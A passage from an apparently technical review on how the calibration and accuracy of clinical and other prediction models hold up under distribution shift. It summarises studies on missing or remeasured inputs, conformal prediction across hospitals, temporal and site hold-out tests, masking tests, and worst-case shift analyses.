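In the paper's two synthetic problems, the correction for linear models brought errors close to those of models trained with labels from the new population. Without it, the squared errors were 1.26 and 1.10 times the outcome's variance, which is worse than always predicting the average. With it, they were 0.19 and 0.21 times the variance.

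The researchers then predicted death within 48 hours for intensive-care patients at two hospitals, training models at each hospital and testing them at the other. The uncorrected models had AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.58, and the corrected models ranged from 0.51 to 0.56. One of the two correction methods also raised the mean squared error from 0.14 to 0.44 in one direction and from 0.12 to 0.37 in the other, while a constant prediction had an error of about 0.09. Zhou and colleagues point out that the hospitals probably also differed in their patients, and that doctors may choose tests according to a patient's condition. Both would violate the method's assumptions.

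### Inputs measured in a different way

An input can be present and still mean something different from what it meant in training. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, describe this with an equation that relates a less precise measurement W to a more precise one X:

W = ψ + θX + random error.

A new glucose monitor that always reads too high changes ψ. If heavier people understate their weight by more than lighter people do, θ is smaller than 1. Doctors may measure an input more carefully in patients they already suspect of having the disease, so all three parts can depend on the outcome. Using a prediction model could itself encourage doctors to do this, by drawing their attention to the inputs that matter.

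Suppose an input averages 0 in patients without the disease and 1 in those with it, with a variance of 1 in each group. A logistic model then gives the input a weight of 1.

| Change between development and use | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with a variance of 1 appears in use | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.5 | Depends on the base rate |
| The same noise was present in development but is absent in use | 0.69 → 0.76 | 2 | Depends on the base rate |
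| Every reading is 0.5 higher in use | 0.76 → 0.76 | 1 | −0.5 |

In the second row, better measurements improve the ranking, but the predictions are not extreme enough because the model still gives the input the low weight that suited noisy data. In the last row, the ranking is unaffected, but a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of only 13%. When a hospital fills in a missing input with a constant, this is an extreme case of the same equation, with θ = 0 and no random error.

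Luijken and colleagues simulated changes in measurement while keeping the population the same, so nothing else could have made the model's calibration worse. They found that these changes can miscalibrate a model so badly that it may no longer be clinically useful. According to Jenkins and colleagues, a later study by Luijken's group found miscalibration from changed measurement procedures in nine real-world examples.

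The timing of a measurement can differ too. Whittle, Royle and colleagues (2017), in *Prognosis research ideally should measure time-varying predictors at their intended moment*, point out that studies often collect inputs after the moment when a doctor would need them. For instance, a model may learn from pain scores that patients reported some time after their appointment, then receive scores recorded at the appointment.

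### Prediction sets across 82 hospitals

Some researchers try to protect patients with missing inputs by giving each a prediction set, a list of plausible outcomes, rather than relying only on a probability. For a model that predicts death in hospital, the set can contain death, survival, both or neither. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the true outcome for a target share of patients, such as 90%.

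The usual method starts with patients whose outcomes are known. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. With 999 patients, the 900th smallest score becomes the threshold. A new patient's set includes every outcome for which 1 minus the predicted probability is at most the threshold. The 90% guarantee requires new patients to come from the same population as the original patients.

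In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested whether setting separate thresholds for patients with and without a given measurement helps. They predicted deaths from data collected on the first day of intensive care, using 106,488 records from 82 hospitals in the eICU database and 58,879 patients in six care units of a single hospital in the MIMIC-IV database. Each test used different hospitals or units for training the model, choosing the measurement, setting the thresholds and evaluating the results. They chose the measurement whose availability varied most between sites. In eICU, this was urine output in half of the tests and bicarbonate in the other half.

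The table shows the average coverage error in percentage points. In each test, this is the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90%.

| Data and model | One threshold | Separate by missingness | Separate by predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| eICU, boosted trees | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| eICU, neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| MIMIC-IV, logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
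| MIMIC-IV, boosted trees | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| MIMIC-IV, neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Setting separate thresholds by missingness reduced the error in all six cases, by a median of 1.9 points, although the smallest reduction could be due to chance. Dividing patients into three groups by predicted risk worked better in five of the six cases.

The benefit was much smaller when You and colleagues examined the eICU hospitals individually. On average, the error fell by 0.45 points for logistic regression and 0.04 for the neural network, but rose by 0.23 for the boosted trees. After allowing for multiple comparisons, none of the three differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. Part of the explanation for the smaller benefit is that too little coverage at one hospital can cancel out too much at another when the results are pooled.

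Separate thresholds also can't correct for a change in why values are missing. They account for differences between the two groups at the hospitals the thresholds came from, but each group may differ at a new hospital. Because the hospitals also differed in their patients and care, the study doesn't measure the effect of missingness shift alone.

The blood test example shows that prediction sets can meet their coverage target even when the predicted risks are miscalibrated. Before the outage, the sets for untested patients contain only "no event", which is right for 98% of them. During the outage every patient gets this set, and it is right for 90%, exactly the target, although the predicted risk is only a fifth of the true risk.

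You et al. showed something similar with real data. They multiplied the odds of every prediction from the eICU boosted trees by a quarter or by four, and set new thresholds each time. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, although the probabilities changed greatly. Coverage among patients who died was 16.1% with the original odds, 2.4% with the lower odds and 59.3% with the higher ones. Since fewer than 11% of patients died, the sets could miss most deaths and still come close to the 90% target.

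### Seven missing inputs in a kidney-disease model

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, tested five models under a much more drastic change. Eniolade trained the models to detect chronic kidney disease from 24 inputs, using records of 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, and then applied them to 97 hospital patients from Boston in a small public sample of MIMIC-IV. The Boston data lacked seven of the inputs, including appetite, swollen feet and several urine findings, so Eniolade filled in each one with the typical value from the Indian training data for every patient.

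| | Vellore test patients | Boston patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with kidney disease | 62.5% (whole dataset) | 23.7% |
| AUROC, five models | 1.00 | 0.48–0.58 |
| ECE, five models | 0.000–0.022 | 0.68–0.76 |
| Coverage of prediction sets (target 90%) | 80–98% | 21–25% |

Isotonic regression had reduced the random forest's ECE to 0.000 on the Indian test patients, but its ECE in Boston was 0.753. The models classified almost everyone in Boston as ill, and Eniolade reports that every model's predictions were too high there. When predictions are too high, the ECE is the average prediction minus the share of patients with the disease, so the average prediction was about 92% for the boosted trees and at least 99% for the other four models.

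Eniolade considers the difference in base rates the most direct cause and the missing inputs the second. But label shift alone can't explain these results, because it would have left the AUROC near 1.00. Most Boston patients would also have received predictions near zero, and the average prediction would have been close to 24%.

It is impossible to tell from the study how much of the remaining error came from the missing inputs, because the Boston patients differed from the Indian patients in several other ways. They were ten years older on average, and their diabetes and hypertension data came from diagnosis codes. Eniolade also defined their kidney disease with a formula based on creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Creatinine was one of the models' inputs, which makes an AUROC near 0.5 especially surprising. Isotonic regression may have contributed to this, because when it is fitted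 to perfectly separated patients, it can give a whole range of scores the same probability and so lose any ranking within that range.

The Boston sample contained only 23 patients with the disease, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an ECE of about 0.7 is far too large to be sampling noise. To isolate the effect of the missing inputs, an analyst would have to replace only those seven inputs with the same constants in the Indian test data.

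## Testing on held-out seasons, sites and years, and with inputs removed

Analysts can find many of these weaknesses before deployment, using only the labelled cases they already have. They can leave a year, season or hospital out of training and test the model on it, or test the model on cases with some inputs deleted.

### Training on the past and testing on later years

Researchers usually split their cases into training and test sets at random, which hides drift because both sets contain cases from every year. Suppose the event rate among similar patients falls steadily from 12% to 8% over ten years. After a random split, both sets have an event rate of about 10%, and the calibration intercept is close to 0. A model trained on the first eight years would predict 10.4% on average, but only 8% of patients in the tenth year have the event, so the intercept is about −0.3.

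Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, propose a procedure called EMDOT that avoids this problem. It imitates what a hospital could have done at each point in the past:

1. Choose a past date, treat it as the day the model goes into use, and set aside all later data.
2. Divide the earlier data into training, validation and test sets. Fit the model on the training set and choose its settings on the validation set.
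3. Test the model on the test cases from the most recent period, then on all cases from each later period, and keep the results for each period separate.
4. Move the date forward by one period and repeat.

This gives one curve for each starting date, showing how a model built then would have performed over time. Zhou and colleagues also compared models trained on all earlier data with models trained on only the last four periods. To control for the larger number of cases in the full history, they trained a third set of models on a random sample of all earlier data, equal in size to the last four periods.

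They applied the procedure to six sources of medical data.

| Data | Outcome | Years | AUROC over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer registry (breast, colon and lung) | Alive after five years | 1975–2013 | Sudden rises and falls |
| US COVID-19 hospital patients | Death | 2020–2022 | Gradual ups and downs |
| COVID-19 patients in Pennsylvania | Death within 90 days | 2020–2022 | Erratic early on, when there were few patients |
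| Intensive-care patients | Death in intensive care | 2009–2020 | Fairly stable |
| Liver transplant candidates | Death within 180 days | 2005–2017 | Fairly stable |
| Chest X-rays | 14 findings | 2010–2018 | Fairly stable |

Models tested on a random split usually had a higher AUROC than any model a hospital could have had at the time. Random splits also favoured the more complex models. For colon cancer, lung cancer and the national COVID-19 data, boosted trees and neural networks at first ranked patients better than logistic regression did, but they ranked them worse once the models were about four years old for the cancers and seven months old for COVID-19.

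The cancer results show how such a test can expose a missingness shift. In 1988, the registry introduced fields that describe how far a cancer has spread, and in 2003 it dropped them. Lung cancer models trained on only the most recent four years of data relied on these fields, and their AUROC fell sharply when the fields disappeared. Models trained on the full history did not have this drop. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these models had also learned to predict without the fields, because their training data included patients from before 1988. On the national COVID-19 data, by contrast, models trained on recent data performed better than those trained on the full history, however old the model was.

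When outcomes take a long time to arrive, the procedure should train only on cases whose follow-up period had ended by the chosen date. A model built in 2000 to predict five-year survival, for example, could have learned only from patients diagnosed by 1995. EMDOT, as defined, trains on all cases up to the chosen date, so its results for the cancer registry may still be too favourable.

EMDOT's results concern ranking, not calibration, so the stable curves for intensive care and liver transplants don't show that the probabilities stayed accurate. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) covered 15 studies of clinical models over time. All 11 that checked calibration reported that it got worse, while only three of the 12 that checked discrimination reported a decline. The review included only studies that tested a remedy,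 which researchers are more likely to do after finding a problem, so it can't show how common deterioration is. It also found no agreement on how large a change counts as deterioration, so an analyst should set a threshold before running the test.

An analyst can adapt EMDOT to calibration by keeping its four steps and calculating the intercept, slope and ECE for each later period. Existing software may not do this automatically. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that trains a model on each period or hospital and tests it on all the others. The program reports AUROC, accuracy, log loss and other measures, but not the intercept, slope or ECE. Log loss, like the Brier score, reflects both calibration and discrimination. The program also trains its own tree-based models, so its results show how much the data differ, not how a hospital's existing model would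 perform.

### Leaving out one season or one site

For a site test with ten hospitals, the analyst trains a model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every hospital has been the test hospital once. If the test hospital shares a laboratory or a records system with others, the analyst should exclude the whole group from training. Otherwise the model will learn some of the test hospital's patterns from the related hospitals.

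A seasonal test can leave every winter out of the training data, which shows how a model performs in a season it has never seen. This is a fair test for a model built on nine months of data, but too severe for one that will have learned from several winters. That model is better tested by training it on all data up to one autumn and testing it on the following winter, which shows whether a new winter is enough like earlier ones for the model to perform well. For satellite crop maps, the analyst can also keep the place and year fixed and change only the dates of the images. Kolluru and colleagues found their off-season errors this way.

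In all of these tests, the analyst must not use the held-out cases for any part of building the model, including fitting a temperature for recalibration, deciding how to fill in missing values and choosing the model's settings. Otherwise, the model will have already adapted to the held-out season or hospital, and the test will make it look better than it is.

The results should include a separate intercept, slope and ECE for each season or site, each with an interval. Opposite errors can cancel when the data are pooled, as the winter and summer errors do in the pneumonia example.

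### Few events and few winters

A single season often contains too few events for precise results. The table shows how much uncertainty to expect for a perfectly calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.75 that predicts an event with a base rate of 10%. The ECE figures are calculated with ten bins of equal size.

| Events in the season | Patients | 95% interval for the intercept | 95% interval for the slope | Average ECE due to chance |
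|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 250 | ±0.43 | ±0.48 | 4% |
| 50 | 500 | ±0.31 | ±0.34 | 3% |
| 100 | 1,000 | ±0.22 | ±0.24 | 2% |
| 200 | 2,000 | ±0.15 | ±0.17 | 1.5% |
| 400 | 4,000 | ±0.11 | ±0.12 | 1% |

A calibration intercept of −0.3 means that the model overestimates low risks by about a third. With 50 events, the analyst could barely distinguish that intercept from zero. To find out how much of a measured ECE could be due to chance, the analyst can simulate outcomes from the model's own probabilities many times and calculate the ECE each time. If the measured ECE is no larger than most of the simulated ones, it is not evidence of miscalibration.

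Testing many seasons or sites also produces false alarms. If you test a perfectly calibrated model at 20 hospitals, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval for the calibration intercept will exclude zero. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) faced a similar problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They had trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions, and the copies' accuracy varied more on some skin types than on the whole test set. To check whether this was because some groups were small, they randomly reassigned the skin-type labels among the images and measured the variation again.

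The researchers ran this test on four skin types. For one, with 437 images, 29% of the random reassignments gave at least as much variation as the real labels, so chance could easily explain the variation. For another, with 798 images, the figure was 3%, but a simple correction for four comparisons would raise it to 12%. They call the results exploratory.

The same method can test whether calibration differs between seasons, with one test instead of many separate comparisons. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the season labels among the test cases, each time recalculating each season's intercept and recording how far apart the intercepts are. If the real intercepts are further apart than in 95% of the shuffles, calibration probably does differ between seasons.

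Shuffling the data cannot make up for having only one or two winters, however many patients each contains. Suppose a model's calibration intercept was −0.1 in one winter and +0.3 in the next, both estimated precisely. A standard 95% prediction interval for the third winter runs from −4.3 to +4.5, which is too wide to be useful. With five winters and the same standard deviation between them, the interval would still extend 0.86 either side of the average. Similarly, predictions for a new hospital depend on the number of hospitals in the data.

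EMDOT's curves become less reliable at the longest delays for a similar reason. Only the earliest models can be tested on data from many years later, so those points come from few starting dates. Zhou and colleagues therefore mark part of the range as unreliable. The points on the curves are also not independent, because models built a year apart share most of their training data and are tested on the same years.

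### Removing inputs from the test cases

Masking tests show what happens when inputs disappear. The analyst takes test cases with known outcomes, deletes some of their inputs and runs the unchanged model on what remains. The software that fills in missing values must be the same as in daily use, because the way it fills a gap can determine the prediction. A thorough test has these steps:

1. Record the intercept, slope and ECE with all the available inputs.
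2. Delete one input from every case, restore it, and continue with the next.
3. Delete groups of inputs that would fail together, such as all results from one laboratory or all answers on one form.
4. Repeat the most harmful deletions at increasing rates, for example in 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of cases.
5. At each rate, first choose the affected cases at random, then choose them in the way that the inputs fail in practice.

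Testing a model by removing one input at a time can make it look safer than it is. If two blood tests carry much the same information, the model can still work with only one of them, but it may fail when the laboratory's computer goes down and both are missing.

Step 5 matters because random deletion leaves the affected patients similar to the rest, whereas real failures often affect particular groups of patients. An outage affects everyone who arrives that night, and staff may skip a measurement for patients who look well. The analyst can imitate an outage by deleting all results from randomly chosen days, and a slow laboratory by replacing each result with the patient's previous one.

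D'Amour and colleagues designed a related test for a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Staff usually measure creatinine, a sign of kidney function, in the morning, but they take extra samples from patients who need close monitoring. The time and number of tests can therefore reflect how worried the staff are. The researchers changed these details in the test data to see how much the model relied on them. If it relies on them heavily, a change in the ward's routine could distort its predictions even if every laboratory result is correct.

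The analyst should also report calibration separately for the affected cases, because a large error in a tenth of the patients barely changes the overall figures.

Masking can only delete values that were recorded. It can show what would happen if a hospital lost its blood test results, but not what would happen if the hospital started testing everyone, because the data contain no results for the patients who went untested.

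### Lost information and impossible values

An input that fails can harm a model in two ways. The model loses the information the input carried, and it may also receive a value unlike any it saw in training. Kolluru and colleagues tried to separate these effects for Prithvi, the crop-mapping model, at 14 of their 37 sites. Prithvi receives six bands of light (blue, green, red, near-infrared and two shortwave infrared bands). They removed one band at a time in two ways:

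- Mean fill replaces the band with its average value. The input stays in its normal range but no longer distinguishes one field from another, so the fall in accuracy measures how much the model depends on the band's information.
- Zero fill replaces the band with zeros, which are outside its normal range. Any further fall in accuracy measures the harm from the abnormal value itself.

With mean fill, losing the red band did the most damage in every region. Zero fill was worse than mean fill for every band, especially the near-infrared band and one of the shortwave bands. So the model depended most on the information in the red band but was especially sensitive to impossible values in those two infrared bands. Writing zeros when a sensor fails could therefore do more harm than losing the sensor's data.

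The separation is imperfect because an average red value and an unusually high infrared value may never occur together in real fields, so some of the damage from mean fill may also come from unfamiliar inputs. Mean fill also measures how much this particular model relies on the red band. A model retrained without it might recover much of the same information from the other five bands.

The experiment measured accuracy but not calibration, and the fill method that preserves accuracy better may not preserve calibration better. Filling missing values with the mean makes the input look ordinary, so the model may stay confident while its accuracy falls. To check this, the analyst would have to calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) and the average confidence under both kinds of fill.

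At the same sites, the researchers tested a more realistic failure by adding artificial clouds and shadows to the images. When these covered only one of the model's three images, the other two made up for much of the damage. Covering all three did more harm at every level of coverage. The researchers consider the model reliable when less than 15% of the scene is covered and unreliable above 25%. Their test varied the number of cloudy images independently of the season, but a region with a long rainy season may often have clouds in all three.

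### Whether simulated changes predict natural ones

A simulated change is useful only if a model that withstands it also withstands real changes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared how 204 image models trained on ImageNet performed on artificially altered images and on natural shifts such as ImageNetV2, the re-collected ImageNet test set. It found little sign that models that withstood the artificial changes also withstood the natural ones.

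Models that are more accurate on ordinary images are usually more accurate on shifted ones too. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues calculated

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − accuracy expected from the model's ordinary test result.

The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to 78 models with no special training for robustness. Among the other models, effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial changes, which are tiny changes designed to mislead a model, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions, but none predicted well consistently.

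Later results look more encouraging. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares models' accuracy on artificially corrupted images with their accuracy on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken in conditions such as snow, fog and darkness. The correlations were between 0.78 and 0.86 when every class counted equally, and between 0.69 and 0.77 when every pixel did. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also reports a strong correlation, but it uses the same two sets of images, so it isn't independent confirmation.

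Two differences probably explain much of the disagreement. First, the 2025 correlations compare accuracy itself, so a generally better model scores higher on both sets and raises the correlation. Taori and colleagues removed that effect. In their data, ordinary accuracy alone predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Second, artificial snow and fog resemble the real conditions in ACDC, whereas ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs that differ from the originals in ways nobody has fully described. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* concludes that researchers no longer need to collect images of real shifts. That goes further than this evidence allows, because artificial fog may be a good test for real fog but not for a new camera or country.

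All three works measured accuracy. There is less evidence on calibration, but in Hekler and colleagues' tests, newer image networks had a lower ECE than older ones on both corrupted photographs and ImageNetV2, so the results under artificial and natural shifts agreed at least in direction.

### Models that differ only under stress

A test result for one model may not hold for another built in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of an image network that differed only in the random numbers used at the start. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs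 was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the corrupted ones.

Calibration can vary in the same way. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. They show calibration curves for two copies. The curves are nearly identical for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one, so good calibration at every known site is not enough to choose between two models for a new site. With only one pair of models and 287 images from the new camera, the comparison doesn't show how often such differences occur.

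Among 100 copies of a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, those that did well on one stress test usually had no particular advantage on another. A model that passes a test with missing inputs may therefore still fail at a new hospital.

In a leave-one-out test across ten hospitals, the analyst trains ten different models, and the model put into use is usually an eleventh, trained on all the data. The ten results therefore describe the training procedure, not the final model. Repeating each test with several random starts shows how much the results depend on chance. To test the final model itself, the analyst can keep one hospital or the latest year out of all training, including the final round. Tests that remove inputs can also use the final model, as long as the test cases were not part of its training.

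Held-out data can reveal only the kinds of change that have already happened, so testing larger or different changes requires hypothetical shifts. Zhou and colleagues expect past shifts to repeat to some extent, which is plausible for a change of data fields or an ordinary winter. But neither they nor D'Amour and colleagues studied their models in daily use, so it remains unclear how well a model's calibration on held-out years and hospitals predicts its calibration once staff begin to act on its output.

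## Calculating how large a shift the probabilities can bear

Analysts can also calculate how a change that has never occurred in their data would affect the probabilities. They choose a kind of change, increase it step by step, and look for the tipping point, the smallest shift at which a decision becomes wrong. The calculation shows which changes would matter, but it doesn't predict which will happen.

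### Sweeping the base rate

A base-rate sweep needs a calibrated model, its original base rate and a decision threshold. The analyst assumes label shift and applies the prior-odds correction for one hypothetical base rate after another. Solving the same formula for the base rate gives the tipping point directly:

tipping base-rate odds = original base-rate odds × (threshold odds / score odds).

Suppose the base rate is 10% and a clinic treats patients whose risk is above 20%. A score of 12% has odds of 0.136, and the threshold has odds of 0.25, which is 1.83 times as high. For a patient with that score to reach the threshold, the base-rate odds would have to rise by the same factor, from 0.111 to 0.204, which corresponds to a base rate of about 17%.

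| Score | Original decision | Base rate at which the decision becomes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Don't treat | Above 34.5% |
| 12% | Don't treat | Above 16.9% |
| 18% | Don't treat | Above 11.2% |
| 25% | Treat | Below 7.7% |
| 40% | Treat | Below 4.0% |

The clinic can compare these figures with its own history. If the base rate has ranged from 7% to 14% over the past five winters, the decision for any patient scoring between about 15% and 27% would have been wrong in at least one of those winters. The more patients there are in that band, the more the clinic depends on a stable base rate. But even if all winters are statistically alike, a sixth winter has a one-in-three chance of falling outside the range of the first five.

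The same sweep can estimate the base rate from unlabelled cases in the new population. *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) describes correcting every new case's probability for each assumed base rate, averaging the results, and keeping the base rate closest to its own average. The search has to exclude rates near 0% and 100%, because the average always matches the assumed rate at those extremes. Like any method that assumes label shift, the search can give a badly wrong estimate if only the mix of patients has changed.

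*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) tested medical image classifiers across a range of base rates. Decision rules tuned on the development data did not generalise to other base rates. Choosing the class with the highest probability was still the best rule for minimising expected cost if the probabilities were first corrected for the new base rate.

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) measured calibration directly, comparing two text classifiers, Jev and a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, on 50 hypothetical sets of class shares. On one dataset, the shifts raised Jev's ECE by 1.7 percentage points more than DeBERTa's, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.5 points. A confidence cutoff chosen to cover 80% of cases gave nearly the same coverage and error rate under moderate shift as under no shift. The size of the difference between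 the models depended on the class shares used, so a single figure is hard to interpret without the range of results across them.

Every base-rate sweep depends on the label-shift assumption. *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (2026), which studies numerical outcomes, notes that widening the range of shifts cannot repair a violation of that assumption. For example, the clinic's new treatment lowered the risk in only one of the two groups. A base-rate correction multiplies both groups' odds by the same factor, so no base rate can reproduce the treatment's effect.

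### Changing the mix of cases behind a score

For covariate shift, the analyst needs the observed event rate in each group of cases that share a score. Let group k make up a share p_k of those cases and have an event rate r_k. The analyst allows each share to shrink to L times its current size or grow to U times, and finds the new shares q_k that give the highest rate:

worst rate = max Σ q_k r_k, with L p_k ≤ q_k ≤ U p_k and Σ q_k = 1.

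One can find the highest possible rate by starting every group's share at its lower limit, then raising the shares to their upper limits one at a time, riskiest group first, until they add up to 1. Raising the safest groups first gives the lowest possible rate.

In the clinic, a score of 30% covers two equally large groups with risks of 10% and 50%. If L is 0.5 and U is 1.5, each group can make up between 25% and 75% of these patients, so their true rate is between 20% and 40%. If the clinic treats patients whose risk is above 20%, treating this group is only just justified in the worst case. If the threshold is 35%, not treating them becomes the wrong decision once the high-risk group's share has grown by more than a quarter, from 50% to above 62.5%.

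The calculation can include only recorded groups. Chance also inflates the result, because the procedure gives extra weight to whichever groups happened to have many events. If ten groups of 40 patients each had a true risk of 30%, these limits would still produce a worst rate of about 33% on average.

Analysts should report the event rate at each score as well as the ECE, because the ECE can change even when those rates don't. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) sets up a sweep of shifts in an input x between −1 and 1, with a true risk of σ(x) and an overconfident model that predicts σ(5x). Each prediction corresponds to one value of x, so shifting the inputs never changes the event rate at a given score. But the gap between prediction and risk grows from zero at x = 0 to 30 percentage points at x = 0.5. With the paper's spread of inputs, moving their centre from 0 to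 0.5 raises the ECE from about 0.16 to 0.26. The paper proposes another measure of calibration that is less sensitive to the mix of inputs.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

When there are many possible groups, setting limits for each is impractical. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, need only one limit, α, the smallest share of the population that a subpopulation may have. The analyst also chooses the attributes Z that can define a subpopulation, such as age and race. With μ(Z) as the model's average loss for cases with attributes Z, the worst-case loss is

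W_α = max over subpopulations Q with a share of at least α of the average of μ(Z) in Q.

This equals the average of μ(Z) over the worst fraction α of the population. The method is the same as in the mix calculation, with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1/α, except that the groups can have different scores.

An analyst can't observe μ(Z) directly, because each case has only one outcome. The method therefore takes several steps:

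1. Split labelled cases that the model did not train on into parts.
2. On all but one part, fit a second model that predicts the loss from Z.
3. On the remaining part, average the predicted loss over the worst α of cases. Correct this average for the difference between actual and predicted losses in the selected cases.
4. Repeat with each part in turn and average the results.

An analyst who can't choose α can set a maximum acceptable loss and calculate α*, the smallest α at which the worst-case loss stays within that limit. A low α* means the loss stays acceptable even for small subpopulations.

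Li and colleagues tested the method on satellite images with 62 types of land use. Four models had nearly the same accuracy, 59–61%, on images from before 2014. One had started from CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and the others from networks pretrained on ImageNet. One of the DenseNet models had the lowest average loss on the early images, but the CLIP model had the lowest worst-case loss on the same images. The researchers then checked the models on images from 2016–2018.

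| Model | Log loss, early images | Log loss, later images | Log loss, later images from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, standard training | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

Choosing by the worst-case measure gave the best model for the later images, although that model's overall lead over the second-best was small. Giving each of the 62 classes the same probability would produce a log loss of ln 62, or 4.13. Three models had a higher log loss than that on the African images, which is impossible for calibrated probabilities.

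However, a high worst-case loss doesn't always mean that the model is miscalibrated. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) points out that the best achievable score differs between groups of patients. The Brier score, for example, is worse for risks near 50% even when every predicted risk is correct, so a search for the worst score could select a group whose risks the model predicted correctly.

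To measure miscalibration, the analyst can replace the loss with outcome minus prediction. W_α then measures the model's largest underestimate of average risk in any allowed subpopulation. For the clinic's constant prediction of 30%, this underestimate is 10 points when α is two thirds and 20 points when α is one half. If the clinic can tolerate an error of 10 points, α* is two thirds, so the model is safe only for subpopulations that contain at least two thirds of the patients.

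### Shifting one mechanism

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, start from a specific process that might change, such as how often doctors order a test. The analyst models the probability of a test given the patient's characteristics Z and moves its log-odds by δ:

P_δ(test | Z) = σ(η(Z) + δ),

where η(Z) is the original log-odds. Everything else stays fixed. The robustness set contains every shift up to a chosen size, and the output is the worst average loss within it.

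Reweighting the existing cases gives the loss for any one shift, but a few cases with very large weights can make the estimate unstable. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues use an approximation instead:

loss after shift ≈ original loss + δ × g + ½ δ² × h.

The slope g is the average covariance between testing and loss among patients with the same Z. It is positive if the model does worse on tested patients than on similar untested ones, in which case more testing would raise the average loss. The curvature h comes from a similar covariance. With several processes, δ and g become lists of numbers, h becomes a matrix, and fast algorithms can find the worst combination.

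In a simulation, half the patients are ill, and doctors test 73% of the ill and 27% of the healthy. The model gives untested patients a 27% risk. If δ is −2, doctors test only 27% of the ill and 5% of the healthy, and the true risk among untested patients rises to 43%. If δ is +2, the true risk falls to 15%. The two errors are of similar size, but untested patients make up 84% of the population when δ is −2 and only 16% when it is +2. Extra tests also give the model more information. Thams and colleagues found that a decrease in testing did more harm to the model's log loss than an equal increase.

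They also tested a classifier that judges gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 log-odds that could shift, such as the chance that an older woman is bald. The worst small shift that the approximation found lowered average accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, compared with a predicted 86.3%. A search based on reweighting found less harmful shifts, under which accuracy averaged 88.9%, although the search had estimated 82.1%. It had probably favoured shifts whose estimated accuracy was low by chance, the same problem that inflates the worst rate across groups.

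The method requires data on the variables that shift. It can change how often certain attributes occur together in faces, but not how a face with given attributes looks in a photograph.

### The smallest shift that reverses a conclusion

Instead of setting a limit and looking for the worst result, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, fix the result and look for the nearest population that produces it. For a quantity θ whose sign matters, the stability value is

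s = max over populations P with θ(P) = 0 of exp(−D(P‖P₀)),

where P₀ is the original population and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under P of ln(P/P₀). A value near 1 means that a tiny shift could reverse the sign, and 0 means that no shift of the allowed kind could. When θ is the average of some variable V, the calculation reduces to a search for one number λ:

s = min over λ of E[exp(λV)].

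A directional stability value allows only the distribution of a chosen variable E, such as age, to change. The formula is the same, except that V is replaced by its average for each value of E.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler applied this to a job-training programme with 722 participants, which raised earnings by an estimated $820 on average. A change in the distribution of any one of age, education or earlier earnings alone could reverse the sign of the effect. Estimates from two real subsets of the participants also had opposite signs, with a gain of $1,637 and a loss of $848, although both had standard errors of over $650.

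The researchers did not study calibration, but their method applies if V is the outcome minus the decision threshold. Take the clinic's patients with a score of 30% and a threshold of 20%. If any kind of shift is possible, s is 0.97. If only the mix of the two groups can change, s is 0.88, because the high-risk share would have to fall from 50% to 25% to bring the average risk down to the threshold. With a threshold of 5%, s is 0 if only the mix can change, because both groups' risks are above 5% and so is the average of any mix. If any shift is possible, s is still 0.82, because a new treatment could lower the risks within the groups.

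### Values that nobody measured

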